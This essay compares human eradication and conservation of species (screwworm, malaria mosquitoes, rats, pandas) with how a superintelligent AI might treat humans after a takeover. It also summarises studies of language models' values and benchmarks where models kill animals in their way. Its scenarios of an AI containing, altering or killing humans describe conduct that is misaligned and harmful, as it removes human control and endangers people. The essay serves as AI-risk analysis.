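The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including cattle, pets, wildlife and sometimes people. A wound as small as a tick bite is enough. The larvae hatch within a day and burrow into living flesh, and an untreated animal may die.

Three US government scientists, Emory Cushing, Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland, worked out how to eliminate the screwworm fly, according to the National Agricultural Library's *The New World Screwworm*. Workers breed the flies in enormous numbers, sterilise them with radiation and release them from aircraft. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that never hatch, and she normally doesn't mate again.

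A simple model shows why this can finish off a population. Suppose there are $N$ wild females and $N$ wild males, and $S$ sterile males compete with the wild ones on equal terms. If each fertile mating produces $r$ daughters that survive to breed, the number of females in the next generation is

$$N' = rN\times\frac{N}{N+S}.$$

A population with a million wild females and $r=5$ would grow fivefold in a generation if left alone. Releasing nine million sterile males in every generation would instead reduce the number of wild females to 500,000, then about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50, and then none. The method becomes more effective as the fly gets rarer, because the same number of sterile males competes with fewer wild ones. Hunting and poison usually become less effective as a species gets rarer, because the last few animals are the hardest to find.

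Real sterile flies did much worse than the ones in the model. Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, estimate that the releases had an average efficacy of only about 1.7%. They think the campaign succeeded in the north partly because cold weather helped kill the flies, and in the tropics because the wild population was already sparse and slow-growing.

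The campaign started in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962, moved through Mexico in the 1980s and reached southern Panama in the late 1990s. It cost more than $750 million. Over Nicaragua alone, aircraft dropped about 120 million sterile flies a week, according to *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*, a history of the programme. Outbreaks continued in the United States after 1966, the year often given for the fly's elimination there, and Gutierrez and colleagues date the last locally acquired case in the Southwest to 1982.

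Most of the benefit went to the cattle industry, but wild animals gained too. When screwworms infested deer in Florida's National Key Deer Refuge, releases of sterile males cleared the fly from the state by March 2017, according to the US Department of Agriculture.

### The screwworm's return

For about two decades, a facility in Panama released sterile flies to stop the screwworm from spreading north again through the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia. That barrier failed in 2023. Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Of cattle and humans*, blame illegal cattle trafficking, as well as reduced monitoring and supply problems during the coronavirus pandemic.

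The fly then spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico. By late October 2026 those countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to the CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*. The first US case of the outbreak was a three-week-old calf in Texas, confirmed on 3 June 2026. By mid-November there were 139 US cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 53 of them from that month, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). No person had caught screwworm within the United States.

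Sterile flies are again the main means of control, but there are too few of them. The Panama plant makes about 100 million a week (Douglas, 2026, *US farm agency says Texas sterile fly facility to open in spring*), which is less than Nicaragua alone once needed. Mexico and the United States opened another plant in Chiapas, Mexico, in June 2026, and a Texas plant should follow in spring 2027.

The screwworm still lives across most of South America, though its survival has little to do with human mercy. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, think that eradicating it there with the existing method would probably cost too much. The International Atomic Energy Agency has nevertheless published a plan to remove the fly from the whole continent, and Uruguay has shown interest in starting.

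Newer methods could make this much cheaper. Scientists have engineered a strain whose females die unless their food contains tetracycline, an antibiotic. A factory could raise both sexes on the drug to keep the colony going, then withhold it so that only males survive to be released. If the factory released those males without sterilising them, they would pass on the lethal gene, which would go on killing females for a few generations.

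The fly's return also strengthens the case for eradicating it because, as Kaebnick and colleagues note, the resurgence suggests that only complete eradication would be permanent. People had little reason to go further while containment worked. An AI might likewise be content to contain humans until some escaped its control.

### Gene drives against malaria

Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, and *Anopheles* mosquitoes spread the parasite that causes it. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that offspring inherit more often than chance would predict. Normally, a parent that carries a gene on one of its two matching chromosomes passes it to half its young. A typical drive cuts the other chromosome at the matching spot, and the cell copies the drive into the gap when it repairs the cut. More than 90% of the young can then inherit the drive, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life*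 (2026).

Let $q$ be the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the drive, and $d$ the chance that a parent with one copy passes it on. If the mosquitoes mate at random and the drive doesn't harm them, the share in the next generation is

$$q' = q^2+2q(1-q)\,d.$$

For an ordinary gene, $d$ is one half and $q$ stays constant. If $d$ is 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% passes 50% in seven generations and 90% in nine. A small release could therefore change the mosquitoes of a whole region, including those in countries that never agreed to it.

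Researchers are working on two kinds of gene drive for mosquitoes. One would destroy a population by preventing one sex from developing, and the other would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to carry the malaria parasite. Tanzanian scientists have built a gene-drive mosquito, and their project, Transmission Zero, takes the second approach, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

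Gene drives have not yet reached wild mosquitoes. In *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*, Pueyo (2026) thinks people could already eradicate malaria and any mosquito species they chose, and is exasperated that they aren't using the technology. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that African countries first need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. *Malaria control*, a November 2026 explainer from the news site SciDev.Net, also raises the question of who should control the drives and set the rules for them.

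Other methods are closer to use. South African scientists have spent a decade learning to breed and sterilise males of *Anopheles arabiensis*, which avoids indoor insecticide by biting and resting outdoors. The country's malaria programme could soon use millions of these sterile males, according to Wits University's *The future of malaria control is … more mosquitoes?* (2026). In Djibouti, researchers plan to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes, a category that includes many insects without a gene drive.

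The Tanzanian project is the closest real counterpart to the editing that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Its scientists would let the mosquito live but remove the one ability that makes it dangerous to people, which the mosquito presumably wouldn't miss. But if an AI treated humans this way, it might remove their ability to build a rival AI, and that would be hard to do without also removing much of their curiosity and independence.

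### When ethicists would accept extinction

Kaebnick and colleagues, a group of 19 scholars including ethicists, ecologists and conservation biologists, took part in a 2024 workshop on whether it is ever acceptable to wipe out a species on purpose by changing its genome. One of them, Maxwell Scott, has researched genetic ways to control the screwworm. The group concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

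| Target | What people might do | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| New World screwworm | Remove it from the wild everywhere | Most members find the case for it compelling |
| Malaria mosquitoes | Suppress them with a gene drive | Temporary, local suppression might prove necessary, but full extinction is avoidable |
| Malaria parasites | Eliminate them | Easier to justify than eliminating the mosquitoes |
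| Rats and mice on islands where they are invasive | Remove them with a gene drive | Unacceptable if there is a real risk of global extinction |

The screwworm has the weakest case for being spared because it can't live without eating other animals alive. It causes great suffering, infections are hard to treat, and its removal from North and Central America has had no known major effect on the environment. The only remaining argument for sparing it is that a species has value just by being a species, and philosophers disagree about whether that is true.

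The mosquitoes kill far more people, so the case for eliminating them looks stronger. The group would still avoid wiping them out, because bed nets, vaccines, better health care and perhaps a gene drive like the Tanzanian one could eliminate the malaria parasite and leave the mosquito. So even people who thought hard about the question would protect the mosquito only as long as they could stop the harm by other means, which include altering the mosquito.

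The researchers are uneasy about their own verdict and ask whether people's readiness to eradicate the screwworm comes partly from a dislike of parasites, or from an old habit of ranking some creatures above others. Western conservationists often say that all species have equal value regardless of human tastes, which is hard to reconcile with how they treat this fly.

The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* says that "mere economic interest would not suffice" to justify an extinction. Governments seem less strict. When the screwworm fly reached Texas, a senior agriculture official called protecting the livestock industry a national security issue of the utmost importance, according to APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*. Two months earlier, another official had cited national security to justify the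 Gulf exemption.

Kaebnick and colleagues also want communities to decide such matters collectively. People who live near a release, especially Indigenous peoples, should usually have the most say, though an extinction concerns the whole world. But this process includes only humans, not the fly. Similarly, an AI could consult every other AI on Earth about what to do with humans and believe the process was fair.

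They call a species fully extinct once it is gone everywhere except in holding facilities. Keeping a laboratory colony makes the decision to eliminate a species reversible, and so less drastic, but it does very little for the flies outside the laboratory. By the same definition, humans would be fully extinct if an AI held the only survivors captive.

### People who want to save parasites

Some biologists defend unpopular species. Lymbery and Smit (2023), in *Conservation of parasites*, estimate that rescuing the California condor cost about $115 million over 35 years. They describe the result as one free-living species saved and one parasite lost. The parasite was a louse that lived only on condors, and keepers probably drove it extinct by delousing the birds when they started the breeding colony. Lymbery and Smit cite one count that two to four louse species have died out because of efforts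 to save their hosts.

The keepers removed the condors' lice on purpose, but they probably gave little thought to whether the louse was a species worth keeping. In a sense they also altered the condor, since wild condors had their own species of louse, though the change was presumably an improvement for the bird. An AI might give as little thought to removing something that lived with humans and looked to it like an infection, such as a religion or a language.

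Calls to conserve parasites began in the 1990s. Parasites may make up a third to a half of all living species, or more. Lymbery and Smit argue that if species have value in themselves, a parasite has as much as its host. They also argue that parasites can be useful because they limit some host populations and affect which animals predators catch. In one experiment, treating wild mice for a parasitic worm left them with more of the ticks that can carry encephalitis.

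Even a global plan for parasite conservation leaves out every parasite that might threaten human health or livelihoods. It also leaves out those that endanger their wild hosts, unless people can keep the parasite on another host or preserve it outside the wild. Lymbery and Smit dispute the second exclusion, but they accept that human health comes first. The first exclusion would apply to the screwworm, so under the plan it would at best be kept in a laboratory.

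The movement has also achieved little in practice. Lymbery and Smit say that few parasites appear on lists of threatened species, and conservation planners usually ignore them except as a danger to their hosts. The movement's existence is still encouraging for anyone who hopes that some AI would speak up for humans, but in nearly 30 years it has mainly produced arguments.

### Killing predators in New Zealand

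New Zealand kills rats, stoats and possums because they eat native animals that evolved without them. *Government allocates $14.1m to intensify predator control efforts* (B2B News, 2026) reports that a levy on foreign visitors will help fund predator control across more than 360,000 hectares this year. This should protect kiwi, kea, bats and several other threatened animals. The conservation minister says that birds such as the mohua and the rock wren have recovered where people keep predator numbers down. The country's long-term goal is to be free of these predators.

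Two decades ago, New Zealand's Department of Conservation removed every rat from Campbell Island, 700 km south of the South Island. The island was six times larger than any where people had tried this before. Royal albatrosses now nest there among fields of giant flowering herbs.

Rats and stoats in New Zealand behave as they do anywhere else. People brought them there, and officials now kill them to protect animals they care about more. This is a different risk from indifference. An AI could care sincerely about weaker beings and still kill a great many humans if it decided that humans threaten other species as stoats threaten the kiwi, and it might even regard the killing as part of its kindness.

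New Zealanders eliminated the rats of Campbell Island, but they aren't trying to wipe out rats as a species, and rats are thriving almost everywhere else. Kaebnick and colleagues know of no commentator, even among those who want to use gene drives on islands, who would accept a real risk of losing rats or mice worldwide. Researchers are therefore trying to design drives that die out after a while or affect only one local population. If an AI followed this policy strictly, it might remove people from everywhere they counted as an introduced species and leave them only in Africa, where they evolved. Humanity would survive, but most people alive today live outside Africa.

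The policy also sacrifices individual animals to protect species. Kaebnick and colleagues describe a gene drive as more humane than current traps and poisons, which implies that these cause a good deal of suffering. Officials accept that suffering because they think a rare bird matters more than any number of common rats. By that reasoning, humans would count as a common species, like the rats, because there are eight billion of them.

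### Restraint, inability or lack of interest

People want to eliminate or redesign very few species. This would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares if people had chosen to leave the rest alone, but for most species they have never faced that choice. For example, Lymbery and Smit cite an estimate that scientists have yet to identify 85–95% of the worms that parasitize vertebrates.

Several of the remaining species survive because people lack the means to eliminate them. The screwworm survives in South America largely because eradicating it there would be expensive. New Zealand's rats survive on the mainland because killing them all is much harder there than on an island. The department reports that deer, goats and other introduced grazing animals now live at 80% of the sites it monitors, up from 63% a decade ago, even though it regards them as a growing problem. A superintelligence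 would face far fewer such limits.

Only a few cases look like restraint. People hate rats, and a gene drive that removed them from islands would save threatened birds, yet specialists refuse to risk the whole species. Many people also hesitate to use gene drives on mosquitoes, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because much of the hesitation is about side effects, public consent and national control rather than the mosquito. It is also easier to refuse a tool that isn't ready. In both cases, the record of restraint is only a few years old.

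Unlike the editing that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, these programmes all target species that harm people, livestock or animals that people value more. None changes a wild animal merely because somebody finds its habits distasteful, and nobody is trying, for example, to give botflies an anaesthetic. An AI that behaved the same way would leave human music alone, and probably loneliness too, unless it came to see loneliness as a harm to the people who feel it.

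Domesticated animals may be better evidence than wild ones of how people alter species to suit themselves. People began domesticating dogs about 23,000 years ago, by one estimate that Lymbery and Smit cite, and have since bred wolves into pugs and Labradors. The Labradors that Musk called pretty happy enjoy living with humans because people altered their ancestors over thousands of years. Wild species mostly escape such changes because people take little interest in them. An AI with just enough interest in humans to leave them a planet might not bother to change them either, but one that enjoyed their company would have more reason to.

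## How far the comparison with animals applies to humans and AI

Conservationists work for animals that can't speak, on land that other people want, and often with money from people who get something in return. A superintelligence with humans at its mercy might differ from them in all three respects. Some of these differences would make humans easier to save than a wild species, and others harder.

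### People can say what they want

An AI that wanted to help humans would make fewer mistakes out of ignorance than conservationists do, because humans have written a great deal about what they need and enjoy, and they can answer questions. Conservationists can't ask a frog which pond it needs, and the Java stingaree died out before scientists had learned what would have saved it. People could also refuse help they hated, which Christiano expects an ordinary helper to allow.

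But speech achieves little with a listener who doesn't care. Pigs show fairly plainly that they don't want to die, and people slaughter them anyway. Conquered peoples often gained nothing by explaining their wishes to their conquerors. Speech also lets people organise resistance or build a rival AI, so an AI would have more reason to fear humans than humans have to fear frogs. The ability to object probably improves survivors' lives more than it raises the chance that anyone survives.

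### Competing for land and for galaxies

Most threatened species live where people want to farm, build or mine. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, argues more generally that the species now at risk of extinction are the ones that are burdensome to preserve. People have to notice that they are harming a species, coordinate a rescue and put up with any damage the species does. A superintelligence able to reach about four billion galaxies would find all of this easy. To spare humans, it would need only slight goodwill, comparable to that of people today. People probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no effort or resources.

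This difference favours humans in the long run, but much less at the start. An AI's industry would begin on Earth, so for its first months it would need the same land, metals and energy that people use. One reader of the essay objected that an impatient AI might turn the living world into computers before it preserved anyone. The author accepted that a stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

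If an AI sets aside a share of its resources for humans, the predicted outcome, in which it keeps them alive without sharing power, holds across a wide range of shares. An AI that gave humans anything from a billionth to a hundredth of what it had, a ten-million-fold range, would keep them alive and still hold nearly everything. Another reader had thought the outcome was fragile, because an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them die and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them.

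### What language models choose when asked

An AI has no evolved empathy, though its trainers reward it for seeming kind. It learns from human writing that includes cruelty and indifference as well as kindness. Researchers have started to test which of these attitudes language models pick up.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested seven models on moral dilemmas that psychologists had already used with people. In one set, two boats were sinking and the model could save only one. The models nearly always saved one human rather than several dogs or pigs, even 100 of them, and they favoured humans more strongly than American adults did. In another set, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was only enough medicine for one. Human participants favoured the human regardless of either's mental abilities. All seven models were neutral when the two had equal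 mental abilities, and five chose the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater.

These answers suggest that the models favoured humans for their abilities rather than their species. That would be bad for humans if a superintelligence reasoned the same way, since it would be far more capable than they are. But the questions drew attention to mental ability, which may have led the models to give it extra weight. The models had probably also seen the same surveys in training.

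Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out models' values from a very large number of choices. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Larger models were more consistent. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers checked. To compare different goods, they fitted a curve to the value $U$ that a model gave to $N$ units of something, such as lives saved:

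$$U(N)=a\ln N+b.$$

They compared these curves and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

Because the curve is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of people saved adds the same value, so saving two people instead of one adds as much as saving eight billion instead of four billion. Going from one person to 500 adds $6.2a$, and going from 500 to eight billion adds another $16.6a$. An AI with such values would get more than a quarter of that total gain from a colony of 500 people. Mazeika and colleagues didn't fit the curve to numbers anywhere near eight billion, so this only illustrates what the formula would imply.

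Two later studies give reasons not to treat such results as an AI's settled goals. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The order of the models' preferences stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change that large would turn a rate of ten lives for one into either 4 for one or 25 for one.

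Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They told seven models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving animals of a certain species. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Urging the models to do their best raised the figure to 77%. A model that ranks human survival highly in a survey might therefore do nothing to bring it about. Likewise, GPT-4o's apparent selfishness might not affect how it acts.

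### What models do to animals in their way

A better test would give a model a job, put a weaker creature in its way and require the model to give up a little to spare the creature. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *HarvestBench*, a computer game in which language models drive tractors on a farm and score points for harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually uses 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. The tractors have enough fuel to harvest the whole field without killing anything.

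One version of the instructions also tells the models that their team will be scored on whether they behave as moral agents, without defining "moral" or mentioning animals. The other version doesn't mention morality.

| Model | Animals killed, with the moral instruction | Animals killed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
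| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 99% |

The percentages are the share of encounters with an animal in which the model killed it. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damage the tractor, so the deaths weren't due to clumsy driving. Some models ran animals over even when going around them used no extra fuel. Most models killed somewhat more animals when avoiding them took more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 17% of the animals when sparing one took 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it took 8. But the instructions had a far larger effect than the amount of fuel, which weakens the hope that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few resources.

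The models' tendency to spare animals was also easy to disrupt. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the rate at which Sonnet 5 killed animals from about 3% to 18%, and Gemini's rate from 4% to 39%. All nine models in the study killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. Humans would not be anyone's property after a takeover, so in that respect they would be more like the boars than the pigs.

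A second test, in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), asked ten models to book holidays. The requests never mentioned animal welfare, and the listed options included things like bullfights and elephant rides. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the worst two 19%. But the researchers had deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so a low score may reflect obedience to the customer more than disregard for the animal. When the models worked for a travel company that valued animals, their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

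The models most often avoided activities whose cruelty has been widely publicized. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only 13 activities, but it resembles how conservation money goes to well-known species.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models to be compassionate towards animals, the compassion extended to humans and to kinds of beings that the training data had never mentioned. If that holds for much more capable systems, developers may not have to specify every being that an AI should care about.

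None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, and some models' responses identified the tractor game as a game. The tests show that today's models can identify what a kind agent would do, and that most will do it when told that morality counts. But they measure behavior under instructions from people, who would no longer be writing the instructions after a takeover.

### Conservation that pays for itself

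Pandas are the best-known example of conservation that pays. *The Value of Ecosystem Services from Giant Panda Reserves* (Wei, Costanza and colleagues, 2018) estimates what China's 67 panda reserves were worth to people in 2010. Practical benefits, such as clean water, stored carbon, grazing and firewood, came to $1.9 billion a year, and what the reserves and their pandas mean to people in China, including tourists, added about $0.7 billion. The total of $2.6 billion is 10 times the cost of running the reserves. A higher ratio of 27 includes $5 billion a year for the pleasure that people around the world take in pandas, an estimate that Wei and colleagues say rests on untested assumptions.

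Part of the return on pandas is the value people place on their own fondness for them. The practical benefits alone are worth about seven times the cost, but they come from the forest, which would store carbon and hold back floodwater even without pandas. Only fondness or kindness explains why a government that keeps the forest out of self-interest would also make sure that pandas live there.

Self-interest also failed to protect pandas for many years. By the same valuation method, pandas and their reserves were worth $0.96 billion a year in 1980, yet over the next decade China lost 70% of its panda habitat and more than half of its pandas. After the government started a national programme, the habitat doubled by 2010, which would still leave it more than a third smaller than in 1980. A benefit spread over millions of people doesn't necessarily persuade someone who wants to cut down trees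 to leave them standing.

*Climate co-benefits of tiger conservation* estimates that 15 Indian tiger reserves kept carbon out of the air that would have caused about $93 million in damage. Selling those avoided emissions as carbon credits at the average market price would have raised only about $6 million. Four of the reserves lost more forest than researchers would have expected without the protection. In *Mapping the Economic Costs and Benefits of Conservation*, Naidoo and Ricketts (2006) found that conservation in part of Paraguay's Atlantic forest was worth more than it cost in some places but not in others.

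An AI might need nothing from people, so they couldn't count on being useful to protect them. But farmed animals suffer because they are useful, and farmers and fish farmers kill more than 170 billion of them a year, according to figures that Jotautaitė and colleagues cite. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with no use for humans would have no such reason to treat them badly. That makes a human equivalent of factory farming less likely, but human survival would then depend almost entirely on whether the AI cares about people.

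### Whether care grows with wealth and power

A superintelligence would be unimaginably rich, so it matters whether the rich care more. Suppose that someone with wealth $W$ spends

$$K=cW^{\eta}$$

on weaker beings, where $c$ is a constant. If $\eta$ is 1, they give the same share however rich they become. If $\eta$ is between 0 and 1, they give more as they get richer, but a smaller share.

The evidence on people doesn't settle the value of $\eta$. Wiedenfeld and colleagues cite estimates of about $6 billion a year for conservation in the late 1990s and $21.5 billion a decade later. The world economy roughly doubled in dollar terms over that time, so conservation's share of output seems to have risen. But the first figure covers only the management of protected areas, while the second also includes other programmes, which accounts for some of the increase. In more recent national reports,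 domestic spending has grown more slowly than output, which would put $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Regular US funding for endangered species has even fallen after inflation while the economy grew.

For humans, an $\eta$ below 1 might be enough, because the sunlight that falls on Earth is a fixed amount, however much else an AI owns. If $\eta$ were one half, an AI whose wealth grew a trillionfold would spend a million times as much on weaker beings, and it could eventually spare that sunlight easily. Delay is different because an AI that waits loses a fraction of everything it will ever have. An AI that expected to own billions of galaxies might therefore refuse a delay that an AI confined to the solar system would accept.

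Wealth also increases the harm people do. Richer people eat more meat and use more land, and many times as much money goes into activities that harm nature as into protecting it. Rich countries also limit by law what their richest citizens can do to wildlife, so those citizens' behavior is poor evidence of how a rich AI would behave if it were free to do as it liked.

### One AI or many

Most people never campaign for a threatened plant, but botanists got plants into the Endangered Species Act, and tribes and fishing businesses won much of the money for salmon. Small groups like these have a chance to protect what the majority ignores when a society has many centres of power. If several AIs shared power, humans might find similar allies among them.

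This depends on the AIs being different from one another. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar values, probably because they learn from much of the same text. If a thousand AIs had the same values, all of them would protect humans if those values included concern for humans, and otherwise probably none would. In the tractor game, when the instructions included a line about morality, death rates ranged from 0.4% to 99% across models. Without that line, every model with comparable results killed at least 84% of the animals it met.

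A minority also needs some power of its own. Conservationists can sue, vote and buy land because other people recognise their right to do so. A caring AI that controlled a thousandth of all resources would have more than enough to protect humans, but only if the other AIs respected its property. If they were fighting or racing one another, it might have to use everything it had to defend itself. A single AI would have no rivals to defend itself against, but if it didn't care about humans, nobody could make it change course.

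### Reasons to spare humans without caring about them

An AI might keep humans alive out of caution. It could one day meet an alien civilisation that judged it by how it had treated its makers, or it might suspect that it lived in a simulation whose operators were testing it. If it spared humans, it could still change its decision later, but it couldn't undo killing everyone. Even a one in a million chance of eventually losing everything because it had killed humans could outweigh the small sacrifice of sparing them.

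Small probabilities can also count against sparing humans, such as the chance that they would build a rival AI. If the AI is in a simulation, the operators might want a ruthless AI to win. Unless there is some reason to think one of these possibilities is more likely than another, the argument doesn't clearly favor either sparing humans or eliminating them.

The aliens would also have to be able to tell how the AI had treated people. An AI that could fake the evidence wouldn't need living humans, and even one that couldn't might need only a small, well-kept group to impress them. China has similarly used pandas in diplomacy, and foreign zoos have paid about $1 million a year to borrow a single pair.

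### The optimistic view of relations between species

Some people are reassured by how rarely one species sets out to destroy another. Species with conflicting interests often help, avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the herd. People look after bees because they need pollinators, swim away from jellyfish, and mostly ignore plankton. On this view, a misaligned AI would most likely treat humans in one of these ways. Greater power would make it easier for the AI to wipe people out, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them, so there is no particular reason to expect the worst.

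The closest precedent is what humans have done to other species, because humans would be facing something far more powerful that was expanding across the land they live on. About a million of perhaps eight million species now face extinction. That proportion probably understates the risk to species in the path of human expansion, since the total includes many in places people have barely touched. Counting the relationships between all pairs of species would make disaster look very rare, but most pairs have little to do with each other.

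Each kind of peace also depends on conditions that a superintelligence might remove. Bees are safe partly because people have no cheap substitute for them, whereas an AI could probably build machines to do anything it needed from humans. Unlike bees, humans could propose a deal, but they would need something to offer. Human indifference usually doesn't harm plankton because people use only a small part of what the sea contains. An AI's indifference would be harmless to humans only if its industry stayed small or went elsewhere.

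Avoiding others requires having somewhere else to go. People avoid jellyfish by getting out of the water, and an AI could similarly leave Earth to humans and build in space. But if it also wanted the planet's whole surface, it could not stay out of humans' way, and greater power would help it take the land sooner.
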